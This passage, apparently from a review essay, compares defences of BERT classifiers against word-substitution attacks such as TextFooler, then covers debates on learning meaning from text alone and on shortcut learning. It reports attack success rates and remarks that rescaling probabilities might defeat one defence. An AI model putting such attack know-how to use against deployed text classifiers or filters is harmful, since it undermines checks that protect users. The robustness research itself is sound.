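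These results support the idea that unfamiliar words cause some of the errors, but augmentation changes more than how familiar the words are. If a business story keeps its label after losing its most typical business words, BERT also has to learn to use the rest of the story, which should make it depend less on single words. The augmented models also made 12 passes over the training data, compared with two for the ordinary models, so longer training might account for part of the improvement.

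### Voting over randomly altered copies

Hauser and colleagues combined augmentation with a second defence, applied when the model is in use. The system makes eight copies of each incoming text, replaces 40% of the words in each copy with random neighbours (again leaving stop words unchanged), runs BERT on all eight and adds up the scores. With both defences, TextFooler's success rate was 3.9% on AG News and 4.4% on Yelp.

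Those rates come from texts that TextFooler had altered to fool the model without voting. Hauser and colleagues didn't rerun the attack against the system with voting. They expect the attack would still struggle, because random copies make it harder to find the words that matter.

There is some reason to doubt this, because TextFooler stops as soon as the answer changes. Many of its texts therefore probably end up just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, where almost any further change can move them back. When Hauser and colleagues replaced a random 5% of the tokens with the mask symbol, BERT returned to the correct answer on 63% of the altered news texts, averaged over three attacks. An attack with access to the result of the vote would continue until it had changed that result too.

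Results for similar defences vary widely. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) lists three other defences that combine a model's answers on random versions of a text. On IMDB reviews attacked with TextFooler, their accuracies were 9.5%, 22.0% and 84.4%, compared with 10.3% for BERT without a defence.

Voting is more useful as a measure of how BERT handles random swaps. Without augmentation, voting lowered accuracy on unaltered news stories from 94.6% to 87.9%, presumably because BERT made more mistakes on copies with many unfamiliar words. With augmentation, it lowered accuracy only from 94.8% to 93.8%. Augmentation therefore removed most of BERT's trouble with random replacements, but TextFooler still succeeded on more than half of the stories. Some words will have appeared too rarely in the augmented data for BERT to learn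 them, but unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain all of the remaining errors.

### Training on the attack's own texts

Adversarial training more directly trains the model on texts that an attack has altered. Hauser and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, they ran TextFooler on the whole training set in advance, then trained a new model on the altered texts and the originals. This produced about 103,000 altered news texts and 179,000 altered Yelp reviews. In the second, they used a faster attack to produce new altered texts throughout training.

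| Dataset | Training | Training time | Accuracy before attack | TextFooler's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | ordinary | 19 minutes | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| AG News | random augmentation | 5.5 hours | 94.8% | 52.4% |
| AG News | attacked texts made in advance | 45 hours | 94.3% | 56.2% |
| AG News | attacked texts made during training | 160 hours | 92.8% | 34.5% |
| Yelp | ordinary | 32 minutes | 97.3% | 90.5% |
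| Yelp | random augmentation | 9 hours | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| Yelp | attacked texts made in advance | 57 hours | 96.7% | 95.1% |
| Yelp | attacked texts made during training | 108 hours | 95.9% | 59.5% |

On the news texts, making new attacks during training gave the most robust model, but it took almost thirty times as long as random augmentation and reduced accuracy by nearly two percentage points. On Yelp, ordinary training was faster and slightly more accurate, but random augmentation did best on every other measure. The Yelp comparison is a little unfair because Hauser and colleagues ran out of computing time and stopped the 108-hour run before it converged.

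In the most surprising row, training on TextFooler's own output made BERT slightly easier to attack. Hauser and colleagues suggest that Yelp reviews are so easy to attack that the altered versions contain few changes, so the model learns little from them. Another possible reason is that the altered reviews exploited weaknesses in one copy of BERT, and the new copy had different ones. That would fit Jin and colleagues' finding that long reviews altered to fool one model seldom fooled another. In either case, there doesn't seem to be a short, fixed list of troublesome words that BERT could learn.

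### Editing examples to remove a surface cue

Reliance on surface cues needs a different remedy. If "horror" occurs mostly in negative reviews, one can add positive reviews that contain it. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) produced such examples by paying crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. For example, "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie ..." became "one of the wildest ever scenes in a sports movie ...".

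Each review and its edited version form a counterfactual pair. Any text the worker left unchanged appears once with each label, so it can't predict the label. Simple word-counting classifiers associated "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones until Kaushik and colleagues trained them on both the original and edited reviews.

BERT's accuracy on original and edited reviews depended on the training data as follows.

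| Training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their edited versions | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 edited versions | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The edited versions help, though some of the gain could come from learning how crowd workers edit, since a separate BERT could tell originals from edited versions 77.3% of the time. Tests on other kinds of text avoid this problem. With the same number of training examples (3,400), training on pairs of original and edited texts gave higher accuracy than training on originals alone on Amazon reviews (85.1% against 80.0%), Twitter posts (82.9% against 79.3%) and Yelp reviews (89.4% against 85.3%).

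However, BERT didn't depend heavily on the cues to begin with. When trained on the 1,700 original reviews, it lost only about five points on the edited ones, whereas a word-counting classifier fell from 80.0% to 51.0%. When a person edits a review so that the correct sentiment label changes, BERT usually changes its answer too.

The results are different for natural language inference. Kaushik and colleagues had workers edit either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI examples to produce each of the other two labels. BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary examples was right on 77.8% of ordinary test examples but only 44.6% of those with an edited premise. When trained on the same number of examples, but with a mix of original and edited ones, it was right on 73.5% and 64.6%, respectively. As intended, the edits also made cues in the hypothesis less useful for predicting the label. A recurrent network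 that saw only hypotheses was right 69.0% of the time after training on all of SNLI, but 44.0% after training on the original and edited examples.

### Why the edited examples often fail to help

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the same edited inference data and tested it on MNLI, which contains more varied text. The model did no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. Adding the edited versions to the 1,700 originals helped, but so did adding the same number of ordinary examples. The edited data contained only about 70% as many different four-word sequences as the ordinary data, because most of each example repeats another one.

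RoBERTa also did worse on a standard negation test after training on the edited data than after training on the 1,700 originals alone. The test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't affect the correct answer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edited examples strengthened a link between negation and contradiction already in the originals. On HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap instead of meaning, all of their models scored below 3%.

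Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the mixed results with a simple model. An example with label y, which is +1 or −1, has three groups of features: r₁ and r₂, which really determine the label, and s, which only happens to correlate with it. On average, each group equals y times a fixed vector:

r₁ ≈ yμ₁, r₂ ≈ yμ₂, s ≈ yμₛ

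An ideal edit reverses both r₁ and r₂ and leaves s unchanged. The edited example has the label −y but still has s ≈ yμₛ. Within each pair, s is about the same for both labels, so a linear classifier correctly gives it a weight of zero.

But suppose the worker changes only r₁. Then r₂, like the spurious feature, stays the same while the label reverses, so the classifier gives both a weight of zero, even though r₂ is genuine evidence. If the vectors are scaled so that ‖μ₁‖² + ‖μ₂‖² = 1 and ‖μₛ‖² = 1, Joshi and He prove that the classifier ends up worse than it would without any edits whenever ‖μ₁‖² is below about 0.77. Roughly, the edits are only certain to help if they cover more than three-quarters of the genuine evidence.

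For example, a worker might turn "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on many such edits learns to compare verbs, but may then miss that "three children" contradicts a premise that mentions two.

To test this, Joshi and He sorted the edited SNLI examples by type of edit and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time.

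| Training data | Accuracy on word swaps | Accuracy on insertions | Accuracy on changed negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs made by word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Pairs made by insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one type of edit helped with new examples of that type and hurt with the others. Including more types in a training set of the same size raised accuracy on MNLI. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion about sentiment in *NeuroCounterfactuals*. They had a language model rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings training on these rewrites worked better than training on edits by people.

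This is useful evidence about over-stability, because every edit changes the correct answer and a good model has to change its prediction to match. It is much weaker evidence about synonyms, because neither Kaushik and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues attacked their models with word swaps that keep the label. Training on pairs where one new word reverses the label might even make a model more likely to change its prediction after a harmless swap.

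### The few examples that contradict a cue

Ordinary training data already contains a few exceptions to each cue. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) examines how these exceptions affect the robustness of pre-trained models.

McCoy and colleagues found on HANS that BERT mostly followed the lexical overlap rule until they added many more exceptions to its training data. Pre-training therefore doesn't remove the need for exceptions, and a shortage of them is one of the better-supported causes of over-stability on inference tasks.

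### Pre-training on shuffled text

None of these experiments changed the pre-training, but in a second paper, *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha and colleagues pre-trained models on text with shuffled words. Chiang and Yogatama (2023) summarise the result in *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits*, saying that word order made little difference to how useful the pre-training was. This may mean that masked language modelling mainly teaches BERT which words occur together, which would help explain why a single new word can outweigh the rest of a sentence.

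Abdou and colleagues replied in *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It* (2022) that the shuffled models still had some information about the original order. The experiment is therefore not a clean test of what BERT learns without word order. Good results on ordinary tasks also wouldn't show whether a model is brittle under word substitution, since brittle and robust models can both do well on those tasks.

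### Whether pre-training teaches BERT its synonyms

Chiang and Yogatama ran a more relevant test. According to the distributional hypothesis, words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. For two synonyms a and b,

p(context | a) ≈ p(context | b)

If masked language modelling teaches BERT that "delicious" and "tasty" appear in similar contexts, a classifier trained on "It is delicious" should also handle "It is tasty". Brittleness to synonyms would then suggest that BERT did not learn this similarity during pre-training, or that fine-tuning removed it.

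The researchers first built an artificial language in which every concept has exactly two words, an a-word and a b-word. Two sets of probabilities determine which concept follows which, and each sentence uses one set. In one version of the language, each concept appears as its a-word or its b-word at random, so synonyms appear in the same contexts. In the other, sentences from one set use only a-words and sentences from the other set use only b-words, so a model has no way to discover which words are synonyms.

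Chiang and Yogatama pre-trained a small network on each version and fine-tuned both on a task that used only a-words. When they tested the networks on b-words, the one that had never seen synonyms in shared contexts failed completely. The other transferred what it had learned, but its ability to do so declined as the amount of fine-tuning data grew. The decline did not occur when b-words made up 10% of the fine-tuning examples.

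Fine-tuning can therefore make a model lose synonyms it learned in pre-training, and a modest number of examples containing the other words can prevent that. This may be part of why Hauser and colleagues' augmentation works, since it keeps training BERT on the neighbours of words in the original examples, much as the added examples did with the b-words.

The evidence from real BERT is less clear. Chiang and Yogatama took examples from SST-2 and MNLI, found the word with the most influence on the fine-tuned model's answer, and replaced it with a random WordNet synonym. They measured how far the output probabilities moved using the total variation distance,

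TV(p, q) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|,

which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They then measured how different the two words seem to BERT before fine-tuning. For two adjectives, this meant comparing BERT's predictions for the gap in "[MASK] is delicious" and "[MASK] is tasty". They also did this for phrases, sentences and whole examples, using paraphrases.

On both tasks, the correlation between two synonyms' distance before fine-tuning and their distance after it was below 0.15, so the pre-trained distance accounts for at most about 2% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's reactions. If BERT's errors on synonyms came from pre-training, the correlation should be higher, because the fine-tuned model would react most strongly to pairs that were already far apart.

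The weak correlation suggests that fine-tuning causes most of the brittleness, but it could also arise because the measure of pre-trained similarity is crude. "The food is good" and "The food is bad" are both common sentences, so BERT's predictions for the gap before "is good" and "is bad" could be similar even though "good" and "bad" are opposites. Chiang and Yogatama acknowledge that predictions for a single gap may miss subtler information about meaning.

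### Training against small movements and overconfidence

Wang and Lin published a broad comparison of defences in January 2025. Several of them use adversarial training on vectors instead of words. At each step, the procedure finds a small change δ to the input vectors x that does the most damage, and trains the model to give the correct answer y anyway:

minimise over the model's weights: max L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

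L is the training loss and ε limits the size of the change. Other defences make the model less confident. Label smoothing trains it to give the correct label a probability of, say, 90% instead of 100%.

The table gives BERT's accuracy before and under attack by TextFooler. Wang and Lin measured the training times relative to ordinary fine-tuning, using RoBERTa on SST-2. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT are versions of adversarial training on vectors. TTSO and TTSO++ adjust confidence differently from label smoothing.

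| Training | SST-2, before → under attack | SciTail, before → under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% → 6.6% | 92.8% → 44.5% | 1 |
| PGD | 92.6% → 8.7% | 93.1% → 50.2% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 92.0% → 8.6% | 93.6% → 47.0% | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 92.6% → 10.7% | 92.3% → 52.2% | 4.2 |
| Label smoothing | 91.8% → 12.3% | 92.3% → 48.0% | 1.1 |
| TTSO | 91.7% → 41.6% | 92.3% → 52.0% | 1.1 |
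| TTSO++ | 91.8% → 43.3% | 93.7% → 54.5% | 1.1 |

Training BERT on small changes to its input vectors hardly helped against synonym swaps on SST-2. If BERT failed on synonyms because it overreacts to such changes, this training should have helped substantially. It probably didn't because even a close synonym has its own vector, so a swap isn't a small change.

TTSO's result looks far better, but it needs a closer look. The method divides the model's scores z by a temperature T = 10 before converting them into probabilities:

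p = softmax(z / T)

Dividing the model's scores by a temperature of 10 during training makes the probabilities less extreme, so the model has to learn larger scores to compensate. To give one of two labels a probability of 90% during training, it needs a gap between the scores of 10 × ln 9, or about 22. If the developer then removes the temperature when the model goes into use, the same gap gives a probability above 99.99999%, which would leave TextFooler with almost nothing to guide its search.

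Wang and Lin present the method as a fix for this illusion of robustness, and training with a high temperature may well produce a real improvement. But an attacker who first rescaled the probabilities might succeed more often, so 41.6% is best read as an upper limit.

TTSO++ raises the temperature when the model is uncertain about an example, using T = 10 + 0.5 H(p), where H is the entropy of the probabilities. With two labels, H is at most ln 2, or 0.69, so T only varies between 10 and 10.35. Such a small change is unlikely to make much difference, and the extra 1.7 points on SST-2 could easily be chance variation between training runs.

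### Making the classifier less steep

Bouri and Saoud suspect that small changes in a network's input cause changes in its output that are too large. Their growth bound matrix M contains an upper limit on each of these effects. If x is the input vector and F the output, then M_ij is at least as large as |∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| for every possible x. When the input moves by δ, output i can therefore move by at most

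Σⱼ M_ij |δⱼ|

For instance, if two inputs each move by 0.1 and their limits are 0.5 and 2, the output can move by at most 0.25. Training then minimises (1 − β) times the usual loss plus β times the sum of all entries of M, where β sets the balance between accuracy and steepness.

Their comparison on IMDB uses 500 reviews and TextFooler.

| Defence | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack |
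|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% |
| Text-CRS, which averages over random versions of the text | 91.5% | 84.4% |
| Growth bound matrix | 92.1% | 90.6% |

A drop of only 1.5 points is remarkably small for TextFooler, but the defence doesn't cover BERT itself. Bouri and Saoud worked out M for recurrent, convolutional and state-space networks, but not for BERT's attention layers. Here, BERT's weights were fixed, and its output vectors went into a recurrent network that did the classifying. The limits in M apply only to the recurrent network, so a word swap could still change BERT's vectors by any amount.

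If a robust classifier can use BERT's vectors as they come from pre-training, then pre-training doesn't make brittleness inevitable, and much of it must arise from how fine-tuning uses or changes the vectors. But Bouri and Saoud don't make the comparison that would show this. They compare their system with ordinary fine-tuned BERT, but not with the same recurrent network on the same fixed vectors without the penalty, so freezing BERT might account for some of the improvement. A less steep classifier could also be more over-stable, and accuracy under attack wouldn't reveal that.

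### Making the sentence vectors more stable

*CDAE* (Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) also leaves BERT fixed, but changes the sentence representation instead of the classifier. A small network compresses BERT's average vector for a sentence from 768 numbers to 128. During training, the researchers replace, mask or delete 70% of the content words in each sentence. The network learns to place the damaged sentence's vector near the original's and away from those of other sentences, and to reconstruct BERT's vector for the original.

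To test the new network, they damaged 3,000 image captions and checked whether each damaged caption's vector was still closest to the vector of its original. When they replaced 90% of the content words with random WordNet synonyms, this was true for about 90% of captions with the new network and 46% with BERT alone.

Heydari and colleagues didn't test a classifier, so this defence can't be compared with the others on accuracy, either before or under attack. Vectors that barely change when 70% of the content words are missing may also have lost details that a classifier needs. The result for ordinary BERT is perhaps more informative, because it suggests that random synonyms don't disrupt its sentence vectors much. With up to about 30% of the content words replaced, BERT's vector for the damaged caption was almost always closest to that of the right original. Attacks often change fewer words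 than that, but they choose them far more carefully, and telling 3,000 captions apart is a different task from judging sentiment.

### What these experiments leave open

The main evidence that unfamiliar words are a partial cause is Hauser and colleagues' augmentation experiment, which would be stronger with a comparison to ordinary models trained for just as long. The successful experiments on surface cues mostly concern over-stability. To test whether the same cues make BERT fail on synonyms, one could train one copy of BERT on ordinary examples and another on an equal number of counterfactual examples, then run TextFooler on both and count only the swaps that readers accept.

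The effect of pre-training is harder to isolate because doing so would require encoders that differ only in their pre-training task, with identical fine-tuning and the same set of checked word substitutions. Chiang and Yogatama's artificial language allows that kind of control, but its sentences have no meaning. Every model here learned from text alone, so none of these experiments tests whether connecting words to the things they refer to would make a model more robust.

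## Theoretical arguments about learning meaning from text alone

Masked language modelling only weakly trains BERT to tell opposites apart, since "good" and "bad" both fit a gap like "The film was ___". Some theorists argue that this reflects a deeper limit, and that a model trained only on text can't learn what words mean. If they are right, and if the missing meaning is what makes BERT brittle, then better fine-tuning can't fully fix the problem. A rival explanation from learning theory is that neural networks tend to learn easy rules whatever kind of data they are trained on.

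### What the surrounding words reveal

The hope of learning meaning from text rests on the distributional hypothesis, the linguist Zellig Harris's 1954 proposal that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Chiang and Yogatama note that researchers widely accept it as the reason older word vectors such as GloVe work. Opposites are the hardest case for the hypothesis because they share many contexts, though not all.

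Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, replaced single words in film reviews using XLNet, a language model that can fill gaps in any order. In "a ___, witty, seductive movie", XLNet produced words like "brilliant" and "charming", and a RoBERTa classifier rated every resulting review as fully positive. In "a painfully ___ ode to bad behavior", the replacements ranged from "honest" and "beautiful" to "bleak". Only the first context therefore distinguishes words of praise from words of criticism.

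A rough calculation shows how little masked language modelling rewards a model for learning the difference between "good" and "bad". Suppose that the two words are equally common, that 90% of their contexts fit both equally well, and that in the other 10% one word is nine times as likely as the other. A model that never tells them apart gives each a probability of 1/2, so its average loss is −log ½, or 0.693. A model that predicts the right probabilities in every context has a loss of 0.325 in the informative 10%, but its average loss across all contexts falls only to 0.656.

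That is a reduction of only about 5%, but "good" and "bad" are so common that the distinction is still worth learning. BERT seems to have learned many such distinctions. In Chien and Kalita's tests, it correctly classified 92% of inference pairs that differed in one word or short phrase, most of them contradictions. Rare words appear in fewer revealing contexts, so BERT has probably learned their opposites less well.

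### Bender and Koller's argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no amount of context would be enough. Their argument has three steps, of which they defend the last mainly with thought experiments:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information to recover that relation.

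It follows that a language model can't learn meaning from its training data.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. It defines meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. The paper also recognises conventional meaning, which stays constant across all uses of an expression, but holds that this too has to connect to something outside language, for example through a way of testing whether a sentence is true.

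Their best-known thought experiment concerns two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to after similar messages. A may accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here, because a useful answer requires knowing what bears and sticks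 are.

When they gave a similar message to GPT-2, it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give far better advice. Most were also trained on human feedback, and many on images, so their success doesn't refute the argument, but it weakens the intuition that a text predictor can't give good answers in an emergency.

Bender and Koller also describe two smaller thought experiments that don't require reasoning about catapults or bears. In one, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never shown a program running, must give a program's output. In the other, a model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that both tests are unfair because the training data lack what the tests require, and say that this is their point.

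### What the argument covers

The argument is about pre-training. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from labelled data, which can go beyond form. The labels in an inference dataset, for example, give the relation in meaning between two sentences. Most of the brittle BERT classifiers in the experiments were fine-tuned on data of this kind, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly, though it might still explain why pre-training gave them a poor starting point.

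Bender and Koller also cite Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments and McCoy and colleagues' HANS sentences as evidence that BERT had learned patterns in the data instead of meaning. Those tests show that BERT relied on surface cues, but HANS has little to do with the world outside language. Someone who had never met a doctor or a lawyer could work out that "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctor".

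Communicative intent matters more for some word substitutions than for others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates the argument to an older distinction between linguistic meaning, which an expression has in every context, and speaker meaning, which is what a speaker intends by it on one occasion. A synonym swap mostly tests linguistic meaning, but the sarcastic review in which "neatest" replaced "dullest" also tested speaker meaning, because readers had to guess what the reviewer intended.

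### Whether meaning has to reach outside language

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the claim that meaning depends on reference to things in the world. They argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role, that is, its relations to other concepts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives as examples "justice", "prime number" and "quark", concepts nobody learns by looking at an instance. Text contains a lot of information about how such concepts are related.

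Bender and Koller anticipate this reply. They argue that defining meaning entirely within language leaves out what people use language for, which is to convey intentions about the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes the narrower objection that even theories based on inference need some contact with the world. "This is a cat" has to connect at some point with seeing a cat and with what people do in response.

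What a word swap shows about a model's understanding depends on which view of meaning is right. If meaning is conceptual role, swaps test understanding directly, because a model that treats "film" and "movie" differently for no good reason has got part of their meaning wrong. Piantadosi makes the related point that one can tell whether a model has meanings only from how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture or training data. If meaning requires a link to the world, a model could handle every synonym perfectly without understanding any of the words.

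Others accept that meaning involves reference but deny that each speaker needs direct contact with what a word refers to. Most people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community that uses the name. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises Mandelkern and Linzen's suggestion that language models may get their ability to refer from the same community.

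*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five things that people call grounding and argues that the one at stake is referential grounding, a connection between an internal representation and what it represents. The paper argues that a history of the right causal relations to the world can provide this connection, and that some language models have such a history, particularly those fine-tuned on human feedback. It also argues that neither learning from pictures nor having a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. BERT's pre-training involves no human feedback, so BERT is a weaker candidate for referential grounding.

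*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers in which about half thought that training on text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

### Whether text contains only form

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, argue against the claim that form carries too little information. People mostly write what they believe, so sentences that occur together can usually be true together. Merrill and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, these patterns of co-occurrence are enough to determine which sentences entail which.

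Their simplest case is a speaker who picks at random from the sentences that are true. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text starts with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then

x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx).

Suppose John is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two. The language has three sentences, "John has no cat", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats", and every text is two sentences long. If John has two cats, "John has a cat" and "John has two cats" are both true, and the speaker is equally likely to choose either one.

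| First sentence, then second | Probability |
|---|---|
| two cats, a cat | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| two cats, two cats | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| a cat, two cats | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| a cat, a cat | 1/3 × 1 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12 |

The first two rows are equal, so having two cats entails having a cat. The last two rows differ, so having a cat doesn't entail having two. Someone who knew only these probabilities could work out both facts without knowing what a cat is.

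Real speakers don't talk at random, so Merrill and colleagues also consider speakers who try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice thought people do. If $ marks the end of a text, then for these speakers

x entails y exactly when p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

When x implies y, adding y after x is as pointless as saying y twice. For example, "I have two cats. I have a cat" is odd for the same reason as "I have a cat. I have a cat."

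The proof assumes an ideal language model, meaning one that knows the probabilities perfectly. Estimating them by counting sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences for entailments between four-word sentences and 10¹⁷ for ten-word ones, whereas BERT's pre-training text had only 3.3 billion words. A neural network can generalise instead of counting, but the formula depends on p(yy), the probability of a sentence y followed immediately by itself. Such repetitions are so rare that ordinary training does little to improve a model's estimates of their probability.

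*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the formula on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. Its score separated entailed from non-entailed sentences better than chance on MNLI and three other broad inference datasets, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. According to the theory, an entailed sentence should be an unlikely continuation because it adds nothing, but the models assigned higher probabilities to entailed sentences than to others.

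Part of the reason may be that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In samples of books, news, reviews and other text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the five before them. Speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in ten thousand. Shared words could also contribute, since entailed hypotheses often reuse words from the previous sentence, which makes them easier to predict.

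The results still count against the strongest form of Bender and Koller's claim. Text contains information about how sentences are related in meaning, and models learn some of it. However, none of the tested models is an encoder, and scoring better than chance is far from reliably judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### What a learner provably cannot recover

An earlier paper by Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), came closer to Bender and Koller's side. It started from the objection to the Java example that code contains some evidence of what it computes. Programmers write tests such as "assert x == 3", which state that two expressions have the same value. Bender and Koller reply that a learner needs prior knowledge to recognise a test as a test, and that this knowledge is already partial grounding.

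Merrill and colleagues give the learner the best possible version of this evidence. It can query an oracle that always reports correctly whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner must then represent each expression so that a second program, without the oracle, can determine whether two expressions are equal in any context.

The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents an expression by the position of the first string that the oracle marks as equal to it. In arithmetic, "2+6" and "5+3" would both get the position of "8", so the second program only needs to compare two numbers.

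If values depend on context, the learner can fail. In one example, each programming language in a family has its own secret number M, which may be infinite. Programs contain a visible number n and an expression that is true if n is less than M. The learner asks about n = 10, 100 and 1,000, and is told each time that the expression is true. M could then be infinite or 1,001, but at n = 5,000 the expression is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001. Asking more questions would not settle which is right, because after any finite number of them, some finite M still fits all the answers but gives different results from an infinite M for larger values of n.

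The result depends on requiring the learner to be right in every one of infinitely many contexts. If n could never exceed a million, about 20 questions would be enough, because each one could halve the range in which M might lie. The model also leaves out the state of the world outside the text. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder.

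The meaning of an English word depends on context, so "urge" can replace "recommend" in some sentences but not in others. But the proof gives no reason to think that this kind of dependence is impossible to learn. A classifier that changes its answer when "film" becomes "films" is failing at a far easier task than the one in the proof, which requires finding a hidden number that might be infinite.

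### From missing grounding to brittleness

Even if BERT lacks grounding, we can't blame its brittleness on that without showing that grounding would make it more robust, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would.

Image classifiers learn directly from pixels, and they are brittle too. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) reviews evidence that they often rely on background or texture instead of the object, so the same object can get different labels in different surroundings. Perceptual input is therefore not enough to make a model robust. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that they never said it was, since they want a model to connect language with what people intend, and labelled photographs do little to provide that connection.

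More text can also fix some of BERT's faults without any grounding. Extra training sentences nearly eliminated its errors on HANS, and Hauser and colleagues' augmentation made TextFooler much less successful. Because all text-only models lack grounding equally, that lack can't explain why large BERT follows the lexical overlap rule less than base BERT, or why copies of one pre-trained model differed so much on exceptions to that rule.

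A direct test of whether grounding improves robustness would train two text encoders with the same architecture on the same text, including image captions, but give only one the pictures as well. Both need the captions because otherwise any difference could come from the extra text. After identical fine-tuning, both would be tested on word swaps that readers had already accepted as valid. If grounding matters, the encoder trained with pictures should be more robust, especially to swaps of words for visible things, such as "beach" and "shore". Its advantage should be smaller for less visual words, such as "passable" and "presentable".

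### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, suggest that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one underlying problem. A network learns a rule that works on its training data and similar test data but isn't the one its designers intended, and it fails when conditions change. They note that researchers in comparative psychology and education have seen related problems, so the tendency may be common to all kinds of learning systems.

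On this account, BERT fails on HANS for the same reason that an image classifier fails on an unusual background. MNLI contains so few exceptions to the lexical overlap rule that a model following it makes very few errors in training. *Be Persistent* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2024) lists vulnerability to adversarial examples among the effects of shortcuts, along with failure on new kinds of data and bias towards majority groups.

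The shortcut theory covers a lot of the evidence, since it applies to images as well as text and to networks older than BERT, and a single shortcut can cause both over-sensitivity and over-stability. But a theory this broad can't be disproved if every unexplained error counts as evidence of an undiscovered shortcut. It explains an error only once someone has named the cue and shown that the model's answer follows it. McCoy and colleagues did this for word overlap, but no obvious cue explains why BERT changed its answer when "Microsoft" replaced "Facebook" in both sentences of a pair.

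### How many single changes alter the right answer

Shortcut learning doesn't specify which rules count as easy. One proposal is that easy rules are those with low sensitivity. For an input x made of n yes/no values, the sensitivity of a function f is the number of values that would change the output if one flipped them individually:

s(f, x) = number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x with position i flipped)

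Suppose a review contains three adjectives, each favourable or unfavourable. Under one rule, the review is positive if most of the adjectives are favourable; under another, it is positive if an even number are unfavourable. The second rule is absurd for adjectives, but it correctly describes stacked negations, because each extra "not" reverses the sentence's meaning.

| Adjectives | Sensitivity of the majority rule | Sensitivity of the even-number rule |
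|---|---|---|
| + + + | 0 | 3 |
| + + − | 2 | 3 |
| Average over all eight combinations | 1.5 | 3 |

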